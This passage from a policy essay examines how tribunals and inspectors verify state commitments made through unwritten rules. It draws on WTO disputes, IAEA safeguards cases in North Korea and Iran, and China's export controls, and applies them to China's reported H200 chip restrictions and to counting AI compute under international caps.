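The complainants did not produce the agreements either. The EU had some, but said the companies would not let it release them for fear of retaliation, including against their pending import applications. The panel proposed that an independent expert read the agreements and answer its questions about them, so that neither the panel nor the other side would see the documents. The United States, Japan and Argentina all objected, and the panel dropped the idea. The United States and Japan objected partly because they thought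 it unfair to make a government answer evidence it could not read.

WTO members must respond "promptly and fully" when a panel asks for information. If a government refuses, the panel may draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party that withholds evidence it could supply. In the dispute with Argentina, the panel drew such inferences against Argentina but not against the complainants. Argentina had signed the agreements and received the letters, so it presumably had copies, and it gave no good reason for withholding them. The complainants were not parties to the agreements, offered other evidence of their contents, and had a plausible reason for not producing them.

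The panel combined the inference it drew from Argentina's refusal to provide the documents with the speeches, articles and company statements, rather than treating the refusal as proof on its own. This makes it hard to tell how much difference the refusal made. On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body said that the documents might have given the panel a firmer basis for its findings, and that Argentina bore some responsibility for the panel's difficulties. Argentina therefore had little to gain by complaining that the evidence was thin.

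A government's refusal to release documents is stronger evidence of a breach when innocent governments would be unlikely to refuse. In a hypothetical case, a panel initially puts the probability of a breach at 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of governments in breach would withhold the documents and 30 per cent of innocent governments would too, a refusal triples the odds of a breach, raising the probability to 75 per cent. If 80 per cent of innocent governments would withhold them, to protect commercial secrets or because they never release such papers, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence against a habitually secretive government, which is a problem for anyone trying to discourage secrecy.

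### Why the "one-off" defence failed

The panel reached six general conclusions from all this evidence:

- senior officials had announced a policy of "managed trade" to replace imports and reduce trade deficits;
- since at least 2009 the government had imposed combinations of the requirements on importers as a condition for importing or receiving benefits;
- the importers came from many sectors, including food, cars, medicines, clothing and mining equipment;
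- some of the requirements appeared in signed agreements and others in companies' letters to the government;
- officials had sometimes made compliance a condition for unblocking import declarations;
- statements by the president and other senior officials suggested that the requirements served to carry out the managed-trade policy.

Argentina argued that the complainants had shown, at most, a series of "one-off" actions affecting a limited number of companies in a limited number of sectors. It said the terms varied too much for any single measure to have precise content. For example, a Porsche importer promised to export wine, while a truck maker promised to keep its profits in Argentina. Argentina did not argue that the companies had acted voluntarily.

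The panel saw the variety of requirements as part of how the measure worked, because officials picked whichever ones suited each company and all of them served the same declared aims. Coincidence was unlikely, given the range of sectors affected and the involvement of the president and ministers, and Argentina produced no evidence for its alternative explanation. The Secretary of Domestic Trade had also said in an interview that managed trade would continue on the president's instructions. The Appellate Body said that a single piece of evidence like this could be enough to prove that a measure will continue, though the panel had relied on more.

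The Appellate Body upheld the finding that a single unwritten measure existed and restricted imports in breach of GATT Article XI:1. It also upheld a finding that the requirement to use Argentine parts discriminated against foreign goods. But it insisted that the measure's content was distinct from both the individual requirements and the managed-trade policy. Conconi and Schepel call this "pure sophistry". They think it should be enough to show that a deliberate policy existed and that officials applied it. Their test seems better suited to verification, because an outsider can look for a policy and instances of it, but would struggle to find a measure distinct from both.

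The EU also asked for rulings on 23 specific deals in case its claim about a single measure failed. The panel refused to consider them because it thought the EU had not identified them precisely enough in its original request. The Appellate Body disagreed, but did not decide whether the deals were lawful, since the main claim had succeeded. A complainant that can prove a few instructions but is unsure of proving a general rule would be wise to include a similar fallback claim.

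Japan made the best argument against a strict standard. It warned that if complainants had to meet the 2006 test in full to challenge an unwritten measure, they would have to prove more than they would for a written one, and governments would have a reason to stop writing their rules down. But under a very loose standard, a tribunal could infer a policy from press cuttings and coincidences, and an innocent government would find it hard to prove that no such policy existed. The panel required enough detail for both sides to understand what the measure contained and how it worked, but not a full text. That seems a sensible compromise, although it worked well partly because Argentine officials had said so much about the measure.

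Japan also wanted a ruling that Argentina should have published the measure. It argued that, without publication, traders might not know when Argentina had really removed the measure. The Appellate Body saw no use in making Argentina publish a restriction that it had to change or withdraw anyway. It added that the panel's description of the measure would help others judge whether Argentina had complied. The panel report therefore partly substituted for the missing text. The Appellate Body also recalled that GATT's duty to promptly publish trade rules of general application covers unwritten rules.

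### Cases with less evidence

In EC–Biotech, which a panel decided in 2006, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU had secretly stopped approving genetically modified products. Companies kept applying, but the EU gave no final approvals between June 1999 and August 2003. The EU denied there was a moratorium and said each application had its own problems. The panel found that a moratorium had existed in practice.

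The absence of approvals was central to that finding, but the panel also considered other evidence. In June 1999 five member states had declared that they would try to block new approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The panel also checked whether the histories of individual applications fitted the alleged moratorium. It found that the EU had breached its obligations by unduly delaying applications, not by banning products. This is an encouraging precedent for a promise about licensing accelerators, because a complainant could start from applications and their dates.

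Turkey–Rice (2007) concerned certificates that companies needed to import rice. From September 2003, the Turkish agriculture ministry refused or failed for various periods to issue them to companies importing at the ordinary tariff, though no published rule required this. The United States had obtained internal letters recommending that the ministry hold certificates back, and Turkey replied that the letters had no legal effect. The panel concluded that Turkey had decided to withhold the certificates and that this restricted imports. The letters made the American case much easier to prove than one based on refusals alone.

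In Indonesia–Chicken (2017), Brazil argued that several Indonesian rules and practices together amounted to an unwritten general ban on its chicken, but the panel was not persuaded that such a ban existed. Brazil could prove that importing chicken was very difficult, but not that a single unwritten decision was the reason. The panel did find several of the individual restrictions unlawful, including parts of the import licensing system, and found that Indonesia had unduly delayed approving a health certificate. These findings gave Brazil most of what a ruling against a general ban would have achieved.

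The dispute closest to window guidance never reached a ruling. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under that name in November 2021, Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would not clear their goods. Some said Lithuania had disappeared from the customs system's list of countries. Companies elsewhere in Europe reported pressure to drop Lithuanian suppliers. The EU brought complaint DS610 in January 2022. According to the European Commission, Chinese customs figures showed imports from Lithuania down by 80 per cent in the first ten months of 2022.

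The EU's case against China ended because the EU suspended it in January 2024 and did not restart it within 12 months, after which a WTO panel's authority lapses. The Commission said only that the suspension was a technical step connected with preparing its written submissions, which might mean that it had trouble with the evidence. Some trade had also reportedly resumed, which would have made the case less urgent and made it harder to prove that China was still applying a restriction. The public record does not show which of these mattered more, so the lapse is poor evidence that China had imposed no restriction.

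In the WTO dispute DS611, the EU persuaded a panel that China had an unwritten policy of issuing anti-suit injunctions, which are court orders forbidding a company to pursue a lawsuit in another country. No law set out this policy. The EU relied on five injunctions that Chinese courts issued in 2020 in disputes over mobile phone patents, with fines of up to 1 million yuan a day for disobedience, and on the fact that China's highest court had promoted some of these decisions as models. The panel did not think that the policy broke the substantive rules of TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement. In July 2025, arbitrators acting in place of the Appellate Body reversed the panel on the main substantive point and held that the policy undermined patent holders' rights in other countries.

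The panel also agreed with the EU on transparency. TRIPS requires members to publish court decisions of general application and to supply information about them when another member asks in writing. China had not published one of the key decisions and had told the EU that it had no duty to answer the EU's questions. A duty to answer is useful because a complainant can prove a breach with just the question and the reply. But DS611 was an easier case than one about guidance given by telephone would be, because judges had written their decisions down and the companies involved had copies.

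### The H200 instructions, element by element

Suppose the United States challenged the H200 instructions that Reuters reported in January 2026. To establish attribution, it would only have to prove that officials gave the instructions. Argentina never disputed attribution, but China has not acknowledged the H200 instructions at all. The reports say that customs sent the message to customs agents, but they do not make clear which officials met with technology companies. The customs message is therefore the better starting point, and sworn testimony from a customs agent who received it would be stronger evidence than another anonymous report.

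The measure's precise content would be harder to prove, because the phrase "unless necessary" is so vague. The United States could avoid relying on that phrase by describing the measure as a decision to admit H200s only with case-by-case official permission, and to withhold permission for most of them. That description fits the customs message, the small quantities that arrived from August, and the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. It also allows for companies being treated differently, as the Argentine measure did. The weak points would be the size of any quota, the criteria for permission, and whether the January instruction covered existing orders.

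China could answer the claim of systematic application much as Argentina did, by saying that officials had given a few companies advice about one product. But Argentina's measure covered at least nine kinds of goods. The United States could point to the earlier instructions on the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, but it would need evidence of a policy connecting them. China's public support for its own chipmakers would help a little. However, the failure of Brazil's general claim shows that several restrictions on the same product do not by themselves prove a single measure. The United States would be safer making narrow claims about the H200 alongside a broader one.

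Whether the measure continued to apply depends heavily on how it is described. Described as a ban that began in January, it had arguably ended by August, when officials granted import licences. Described as a requirement to obtain permission, it was still in force in November, if Reuters' account of the chips in Hong Kong is right. But officials changed their position at least twice in ten months, and no Chinese minister is known to have said publicly that the restrictions would continue.

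Press reports alone would probably not be enough. The complainants in the Argentina case had hundreds of exhibits, many of them from the Argentine government, whereas the January reports rest on a few unnamed sources. With Nvidia's help, American officials could add cancelled orders, correspondence with customers, shipping records and sworn statements. Nvidia's executives also discuss China on earnings calls, a kind of evidence the Argentina panel was willing to consider. With that material, the narrower claim about import permission looks provable. Chinese buyers would be the best witnesses to what officials said, but they have at least as much reason to fear retaliation as Argentina's importers did.

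The United States could also claim that China failed to publish the measure, since GATT requires publication and China promised when it joined the WTO that it would enforce only published trade rules. China might reply that an instruction to a few companies is not of general application. That argument would be harder to make about the message to customs agents, because it reportedly applied to every H200 at the border.

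### Delay, appeals and national security

The EU's complaint against Argentina took two years and eight months, from filing in May 2012 to the end of the appeal in January 2015. DS611 took almost three and a half years. China's H200 restrictions changed within about seven months, by which time a panel might still have been receiving its first written submissions. WTO remedies also don't normally cover past harm, so a government that withdraws a restriction just before it has to comply faces no penalty for the years the restriction was in effect.

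Even a clear ruling may not become final. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 and has had no members since November 2020. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which prevents the WTO from adopting the panel's report. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, which is how DS611 reached a final result. The United States has not joined them, so either it or China could appeal a ruling on the other's complaint about chips and keep the WTO from adopting it.

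GATT's security exception is a further obstacle because it lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed. The United States disagrees and maintains that each state judges its own security needs. It took the same position when China challenged American chip export controls in December 2022, so it would struggle to argue the opposite in a case about the H200.

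The exception also lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Argentina had no such excuse for withholding its agreements with car importers and supermarkets. China could claim one for instructions about AI chips, as could the United States for its export licence files. A panel might still infer something from such a refusal, but it would have much less reason to take it as a sign that the documents proved a breach.

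## How arms control verifies state practice

Some arms control treaties give a permanent body of inspectors the right to visit sites, and most of what the inspectors check is physical. A WTO panel has no inspectors and relies on evidence that governments and companies bring to it, often years after officials gave an instruction.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. Inspectors check this mainly by measuring uranium and plutonium, and pay much less attention to a country's atomic energy laws. A law against building bombs would not stop the government that passed it, since officials could ignore it in secret. Inspectors can also detect missing plutonium without having to decide whether an official ordered or suggested its removal.

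Other commitments depend on how officials administer rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pass laws that bind their own companies. How well a state keeps a promise not to help other countries get weapons depends on its export licensing offices and customs posts. Even nuclear inspectors rely on a national authority to keep accounts of nuclear material, so they have to judge how competent it is.

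### Correct and complete declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes through accounting and inspections, which it calls safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must declare all its nuclear material. The declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

Inspectors can check correctness by sampling. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms each. To steal 8 kilograms by emptying containers, the state must empty four. If inspectors measure 88 containers at random, the chance that they miss all four is

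(112 × 111 × 110 × 109) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.10,

so they would catch the theft about 90 per cent of the time. But no amount of sampling in the store would find a container that the state keeps somewhere else.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that the IAEA regularly visited. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. It requires states that adopt it to declare more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside declared facilities. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used this access at three undeclared locations in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each, as the IAEA's head later told its board.

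Even with the extra access, it is still hard to establish that a state's declarations are complete. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use. It had not finished looking for undeclared material in those states, which does not imply that it suspected them of having any.

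### How North Korea's samples led to a demand for inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May, it declared its nuclear material and said it had separated a little plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste left from separating it. By July, they had found that the two did not match each other or the declared history of the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

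Inspectors can tell from a plutonium sample when it was separated. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed one year after separation, and about 14 per cent after three years. Samples of clearly different ages therefore cannot all come from one operation.

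Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, explained the findings in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). He compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The analyses suggested several operations and indicated that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but they could not show whether it had grams or kilograms.

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, Blix said, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the IAEA looked for the waste. According to a United Nations account, the United States supplied satellite images of two likely waste stores. North Korean officials had told IAEA visitors that one building had a single storey, but images taken during its construction showed a lower level, since hidden by landscaping. At the other site, North Korea had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and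 planted trees.

The IAEA first asked for an informal visit. When North Korea did not agree, the agency demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. Its agreement with North Korea allowed one if the state's information and explanations were "not adequate" for the agency to do its job, so the agency did not have to prove a breach first. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. Blix answered that military equipment did not exempt a site, although inspectors could take steps to protect legitimate secrets.

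On 1 April the board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by denying access and information, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. Refusing access was itself a breach, so the board did not have to know what was under the building. In the WTO dispute over Argentina's import restrictions, by contrast, the panel had to decide how much it could infer from documents that Argentina withheld.

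The finding did not gain the inspectors access. North Korea had already announced that it would leave the NPT, and almost ten years later the IAEA (2002) still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

### Judging a whole state

Since the 1990s the IAEA has increasingly assessed each country as a whole, as well as checking its facilities one by one. Analysts work out how a state could get material for a weapon, for example by diverting declared uranium or by building a secret enrichment plant. They look for signs of each route in declarations, inspection results, trade data, satellite images and information from other governments.

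In a hypothetical case, an exporting country reports selling 500 specialised vacuum pumps to a company in Country A, which has not declared any plant that would use them. A satellite image shows a new building with an unusually large power supply near the company's warehouse. The pumps and the building could have innocent uses, but together they justify questioning Country A and perhaps requesting access.

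Under the IAEA's state-level concept, "state-specific factors" can affect how the agency applies safeguards in a country. The *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists six kinds of factors, including the country's nuclear technology, the technical capabilities of its national accounting system, and how well it cooperates with the agency. Inspectors can count enrichment plants, but they have to use judgement to rate cooperation.

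Russia has objected most persistently. At board meetings from 2012, it questioned whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). The Russian diplomat Berdennikov argued in 2014 that the concept made safeguards "prone to politicization" because a state might face more inspections due to prejudice rather than technical analysis. In 2026, Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations still called state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the board receives a comprehensive report and decides on them.

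The IAEA answered in 2014 that it would use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It said that measuring nuclear material would remain central to its work and that the concept would give neither the agency nor states new rights or duties. This is a good answer to the charge that the IAEA was exceeding its powers, but a less convincing one to the charge of subjectivity, since officials following uniform procedures must still decide how much a late reply or an awkward meeting should count.

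The North Korean case supports the IAEA's use of information from third parties. Inspectors used other governments' pictures to decide where to look, and samples from the sites could have shown that the pictures were misleading. Much of the evidence about administrative guidance cannot be tested this way. If B's intelligence service reported a telephone call in which an official in A discouraged a purchase, a neutral body could not check the report by taking physical samples. Russia's objection would therefore have more force against a whole-state assessment of compute policy than it has against nuclear safeguards.

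### Iran and modified Code 3.1

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to supply design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. More technical documents, called Subsidiary Arrangements, define "as early as possible". Under their original Code 3.1, states normally had to report a facility at least 180 days before material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA's board changed the code so that states must report once they decide to build. For a plant that takes five years to build, this gives inspectors four and a half more years of notice.

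Iran accepted the modified code by letter in February 2003. In March 2007, the day after the Security Council imposed further sanctions, a government spokesman announced on state television that Iran was suspending the code, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone and that the agreement contained no procedure for suspending them.

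The disagreement became urgent in September 2009, when Iran disclosed an enrichment plant near Qom. In *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, Acton (2009) pointed out that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to change them without consulting parliament. He concluded that Iran had broken its obligations even if it chose to build the plant after March 2007. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), the law scholar Dan Joyner countered that Subsidiary Arrangements might not be legally binding at all.

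The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) called Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but said it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agency had accepted the older reporting code as satisfying the agreement for some 22 years before changing it. Iran had also refused to let inspectors check the design of a reactor at Arak. The adviser considered that refusal inconsistent with the agreement, which gave the IAEA a continuing right to check designs regardless of the code's reporting dates.

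The agency has since taken a firmer position. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes Iran's failure to apply the modified code as contrary to its safeguards agreement. The agreement's wording had not changed. But according to a resolution of the IAEA board (2026), the Security Council had required Iran in 2010 to comply with the agreement fully, including by applying the code. Iran again stopped applying the code in February 2021. It is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the code.

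Similarly, a compute agreement might state a general duty in the treaty and let officials decide by letter which chips count and when to report a new data centre. A government that wanted to escape the duty could then keep affirming the treaty but deny that the letter was binding.

When a state reports a nuclear site late, inspectors may lose the chance to see it. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites before inspectors could visit. A year later, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that inspectors still had not seen it. Had Iran reported its decision to build the plant, inspectors might have seen the site before the war.

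Iran's other material shows how quickly even a good measurement can go out of date. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. By June 2026 the agency could not say how much remained or where it was.

Iran says safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". Its foreign ministry also accused the agency of one-sided reporting that did not name the attacks as the main cause of the problem, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). A country in this position might refuse inspections whether or not it had diverted anything, so the refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than North Korea's was. But the refusal still leaves the agency unable to give any assurance. The board voted 23 to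 3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto action there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### China's export promises in the 1990s

The closest arms control precedent for unpublished chip rules is China's control of sensitive exports. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, it pledged to place its nuclear exports under safeguards and not to assist weapons programmes. It joined the NPT in 1992 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It also gave the United States assurances outside any treaty, including promises in 1992 and 1994 to limit missile exports and a promise in May 1996 not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities.

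Until the mid-1990s, China carried out its promises to control sensitive exports mostly through internal directives. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros 2005), a RAND study that draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials, describes these controls as executive decrees with no basis in published law. Only certain state trading firms could export sensitive goods. In the 1980s, the ministry that ran the nuclear industry also decided on nuclear exports, even though it wanted the foreign currency they earned. During talks in the mid-1990s, Chinese diplomats told their American counterparts several times that internal lists of controlled goods existed but refused to show them, so the Americans could not check what was on the lists or confirm that they existed.

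Analysts judged China's export controls largely by what China shipped. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a report for Congress, names Pakistan, North Korea and Iran among the recipients of Chinese technology. A shipment can show that controls failed without showing why. According to Medeiros, China gave Pakistan a nuclear weapon design in the early 1980s as a deliberate policy, presumably decided at the highest level. In 1982 a broker sold Chinese heavy water, which some reactors need, to India for its weapons programme. China had no reason to arm its main regional rival, so that sale looks like a failure of control.

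The same difficulty arose over a Chinese company's 1995 sale of ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts, to an institute involved in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The sale became public in early 1996. American officials knew what the company had sold but had much less evidence about who had approved it, and Chinese officials said that senior leaders had not known about it. The State Department imposed no sanctions, and China gave its May 1996 promise.

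Intelligence about shipments could also be wrong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched its cargo in Saudi Arabia and found none. China could disprove the charge because inspectors could search the ship's containers, but it could not have disproved an accusation that officials had privately told exporters to ignore the rules.

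China gradually replaced the internal directives with published rules. It issued regulations on chemicals in 1995 and on nuclear equipment and technology in 1997, then covered nuclear goods with civilian uses in 1998. It added missile controls in August 2002, part of what Lieggi describes as a comprehensive set of measures that China issued within a few months. The nuclear and chemical rules included lists of controlled goods that drew on international lists.

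Medeiros gives several reasons for the change. Chinese officials told him that the ring magnet affair had exposed the weakness of internal controls. The United States made the 1997 nuclear regulations a condition for activating a dormant nuclear cooperation agreement. China also moved faster where a treaty was specific. The Chemical Weapons Convention required export controls on listed chemicals, and China issued rules before ratifying it. The NPT was vaguer, and China published no comparable nuclear rules for five years after joining. Two treaties are a small sample, and American pressure affected both subjects, but the contrast suggests that a compute commitment should spell out any rules a state is expected to publish.

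China's published export rules did not ensure compliance. By April 2005, only two cases of China punishing exporters for breaking the rules were publicly known. Chinese officials often learned of illegal exports from foreign intelligence, and Medeiros thought they were reluctant to investigate large state companies. Lieggi notes that sales of sensitive goods still caused concern after 2002. But American officials could now compare a shipment with a list that both governments could read, instead of arguing about whether the list existed.

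### What licence refusals reveal

Governments that control exports also share some information about how they apply their rules. Four groups of supplier countries coordinate controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and technology with military uses. Members tell each other in confidence when they refuse certain licences, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply get the goods from another.

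Under Wassenaar's rules, members report each refusal to approve a sale of more sensitive civilian technology within 60 days, and preferably within 30. For less sensitive items, they report total refusals twice a year. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, but it must tell the group if the two sales are essentially identical and the refusal came within the past three years.

These notices let other governments see individual decisions in files closed to the public. Over time, they could show whether a country refuses some buyers more often than others. A government could also use them to check whether its partners take a shared rule as seriously as they claim.

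Members report the applications they refuse, but not those that companies never made. If an importer asks for fewer accelerators after an official's hint, and the licensing office approves the smaller request, the office has no refusal to report. A country that regulated mainly through such hints could approve almost every licence application it received.

The notices also depend on competent record-keeping. Medeiros found that, about a year after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, its commerce ministry had no computerised database of the export licences it had granted or refused. An incomplete set of notices from such a ministry could reflect poor administration more than concealment.

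### How much verification is enough

American officials have used two terms for the verification a treaty needs. In the 1970s they called for "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States could detect a violation large enough to affect its security in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which it presented as a stricter standard. The two definitions differed less than the political argument suggested. When the administration's adviser Paul Nitze defined "effective" for senators in 1988, he also asked whether the United States would detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefits of the violation. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should detect patterns of minor violations.

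Nitze's test depends on timing. Verification is good enough if

time to detect + time to respond < time for the violator to gain a significant advantage.

The IAEA applies similar reasoning to nuclear material. It aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. It promises "credible" assurance because absolute assurance is impossible. Blix told the Security Council that safeguards should uncover breaches "with a high degree of probability".

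The threshold for a significant violation is harder to define for a promise about licensing accelerators. One late licence probably does not matter, but delays that keep a country's companies from training models for a year might. Baker's concern with patterns fits this kind of promise better than Nitze's definition does, because officials can restrict trade through many small decisions. The timing test still applies. China's reported restrictions on the H200 changed so quickly that detecting the first one after a year would have been too late for an effective response.

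### Plutonium and spoken instructions

The IAEA can calculate its chance of detecting a theft because it knows how many containers a store should hold and how much plutonium each should contain. Nobody has a similar list of conversations between officials and companies, so inspectors could not sample them in the same way. Counting the conversations would not measure the harm either, since one call to an executive at a large company could stop more purchases than a hundred calls to small firms.

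Interviews are the nearest substitute for a sample, but arms inspectors have found them difficult. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, the Security Council gave them the right to interview scientists in private, but many scientists would not speak without an official or a tape recorder in the room. A purchasing manager who needs the ministry's approval for her next project would have similar reasons to be careful.

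Blix's point that plutonium is easier to hide than the waste from making it partly applies to unpublished guidance, since officials can hide an instruction more easily than thousands of cancelled orders. But companies cancel orders for many reasons, whereas waste of a particular composition has very few possible causes. A clear mismatch between plutonium and waste is therefore much stronger evidence than a collapse in orders, because it would hardly ever occur if the declaration were true.

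China's export promises are a better match for compute commitments, since they also depended on officials' instructions to companies. The comparison is still most useful for promises not to export chips to a country. A forbidden export leaves physical evidence, such as a Chinese magnet in a Pakistani laboratory, but when officials quietly discourage imports, the evidence is that companies did not order chips.

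## Checking quantities of compute when the rules cannot be seen

Many proposals for AI agreements concentrate on quantities because inspectors can count chips but cannot sample conversations between officials and companies. A cap on accelerators binds a state whatever its domestic rules are. If Country A promised to keep no more than a million accelerators and has 1.2 million, it is in breach whether the excess resulted from a regulation, a telephone call or carelessness. On this argument, Country B never needs to read A's rules.

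The argument is a good one for caps, provided B can count accurately, find chips A has not declared, and get the access it needs from A's officials.

### Counting a country's chips

In an invented example, A declares that it has 800,000 accelerators. B estimates that A's factories have made 500,000, with a standard error (the typical size of a random mistake) of 10 per cent. It estimates that A has imported 400,000, with a standard error of 5 per cent, and it knows that A has retired 50,000. B's estimate of the stock is

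500,000 + 400,000 − 50,000 = 850,000.

The standard errors are 50,000 chips for production and 20,000 for imports. If the mistakes are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is

√(50,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 54,000.

A's declaration is 50,000 chips below B's estimate, which is less than one standard error. If the declaration were true, B would still get an estimate at least this high about 18 per cent of the time, so B has not shown that it is false. A would have to declare fewer than about 744,000 chips for its declaration to fall outside the usual 95 per cent range.

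If 50,000 hidden chips were as fast as Nvidia's H200 and ran at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than 15 times the European Union's threshold for notification.

The same estimate of 850,000 could still make B fairly confident that A was keeping to a cap of one million, which is almost three standard errors higher. Better data on production would help B most. Halving the production error would reduce the combined error to about 32,000, while perfect import data would only reduce it to 50,000.

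This calculation covers random mistakes but not chips that never enter the records. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an older relative of the H200. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Official trade records can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If B relied on the exporter's figures, it could be badly wrong about imports while reporting a small standard error.

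The two sides also have to agree on what to count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and Nvidia's B300 about 2.5 times. A stock of 850,000 chips could therefore equal anywhere from 650,000 to 2.1 million H100s, depending on the mix. The sides must also agree whether to include workstation chips that can run AI models, or chips stored in a warehouse in Hong Kong. If A's officials settled such questions in a private instruction to the people compiling the declaration, B could not interpret the total. Even under a cap, which B can check without knowing A's rules on buying chips, B needs to know how A counts them.

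### Finding data centres that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers how small a data centre must be before outsiders cannot find it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has a large water-cooled chiller plant that is visible from space. A site with 1,000 is more likely to have air-cooled chillers, which are harder to tell from those on other buildings. A hundred H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

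Electricity use also becomes less informative as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100-equivalents. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

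How well satellite images and electricity data can verify a cap on training compute depends on the size of the cap. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would set a strict limit on the operations in a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A developer running H100s at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days would need about 320,000 of them to reach 10^27 operations, but only about 320 to reach 10^24. The larger number would be very hard to hide in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the lowest limit. It would combine satellite images with electricity data, partly because governments can share electricity data more readily than intelligence, but neither source is likely to reveal a site with 320 chips.

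Better algorithms also make verification harder. As developers learn to get the same results from less compute, a treaty has to lower its limits to keep covering the same capabilities, and inspectors have to find smaller sites.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Chip production is a good place to start because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need.

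Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

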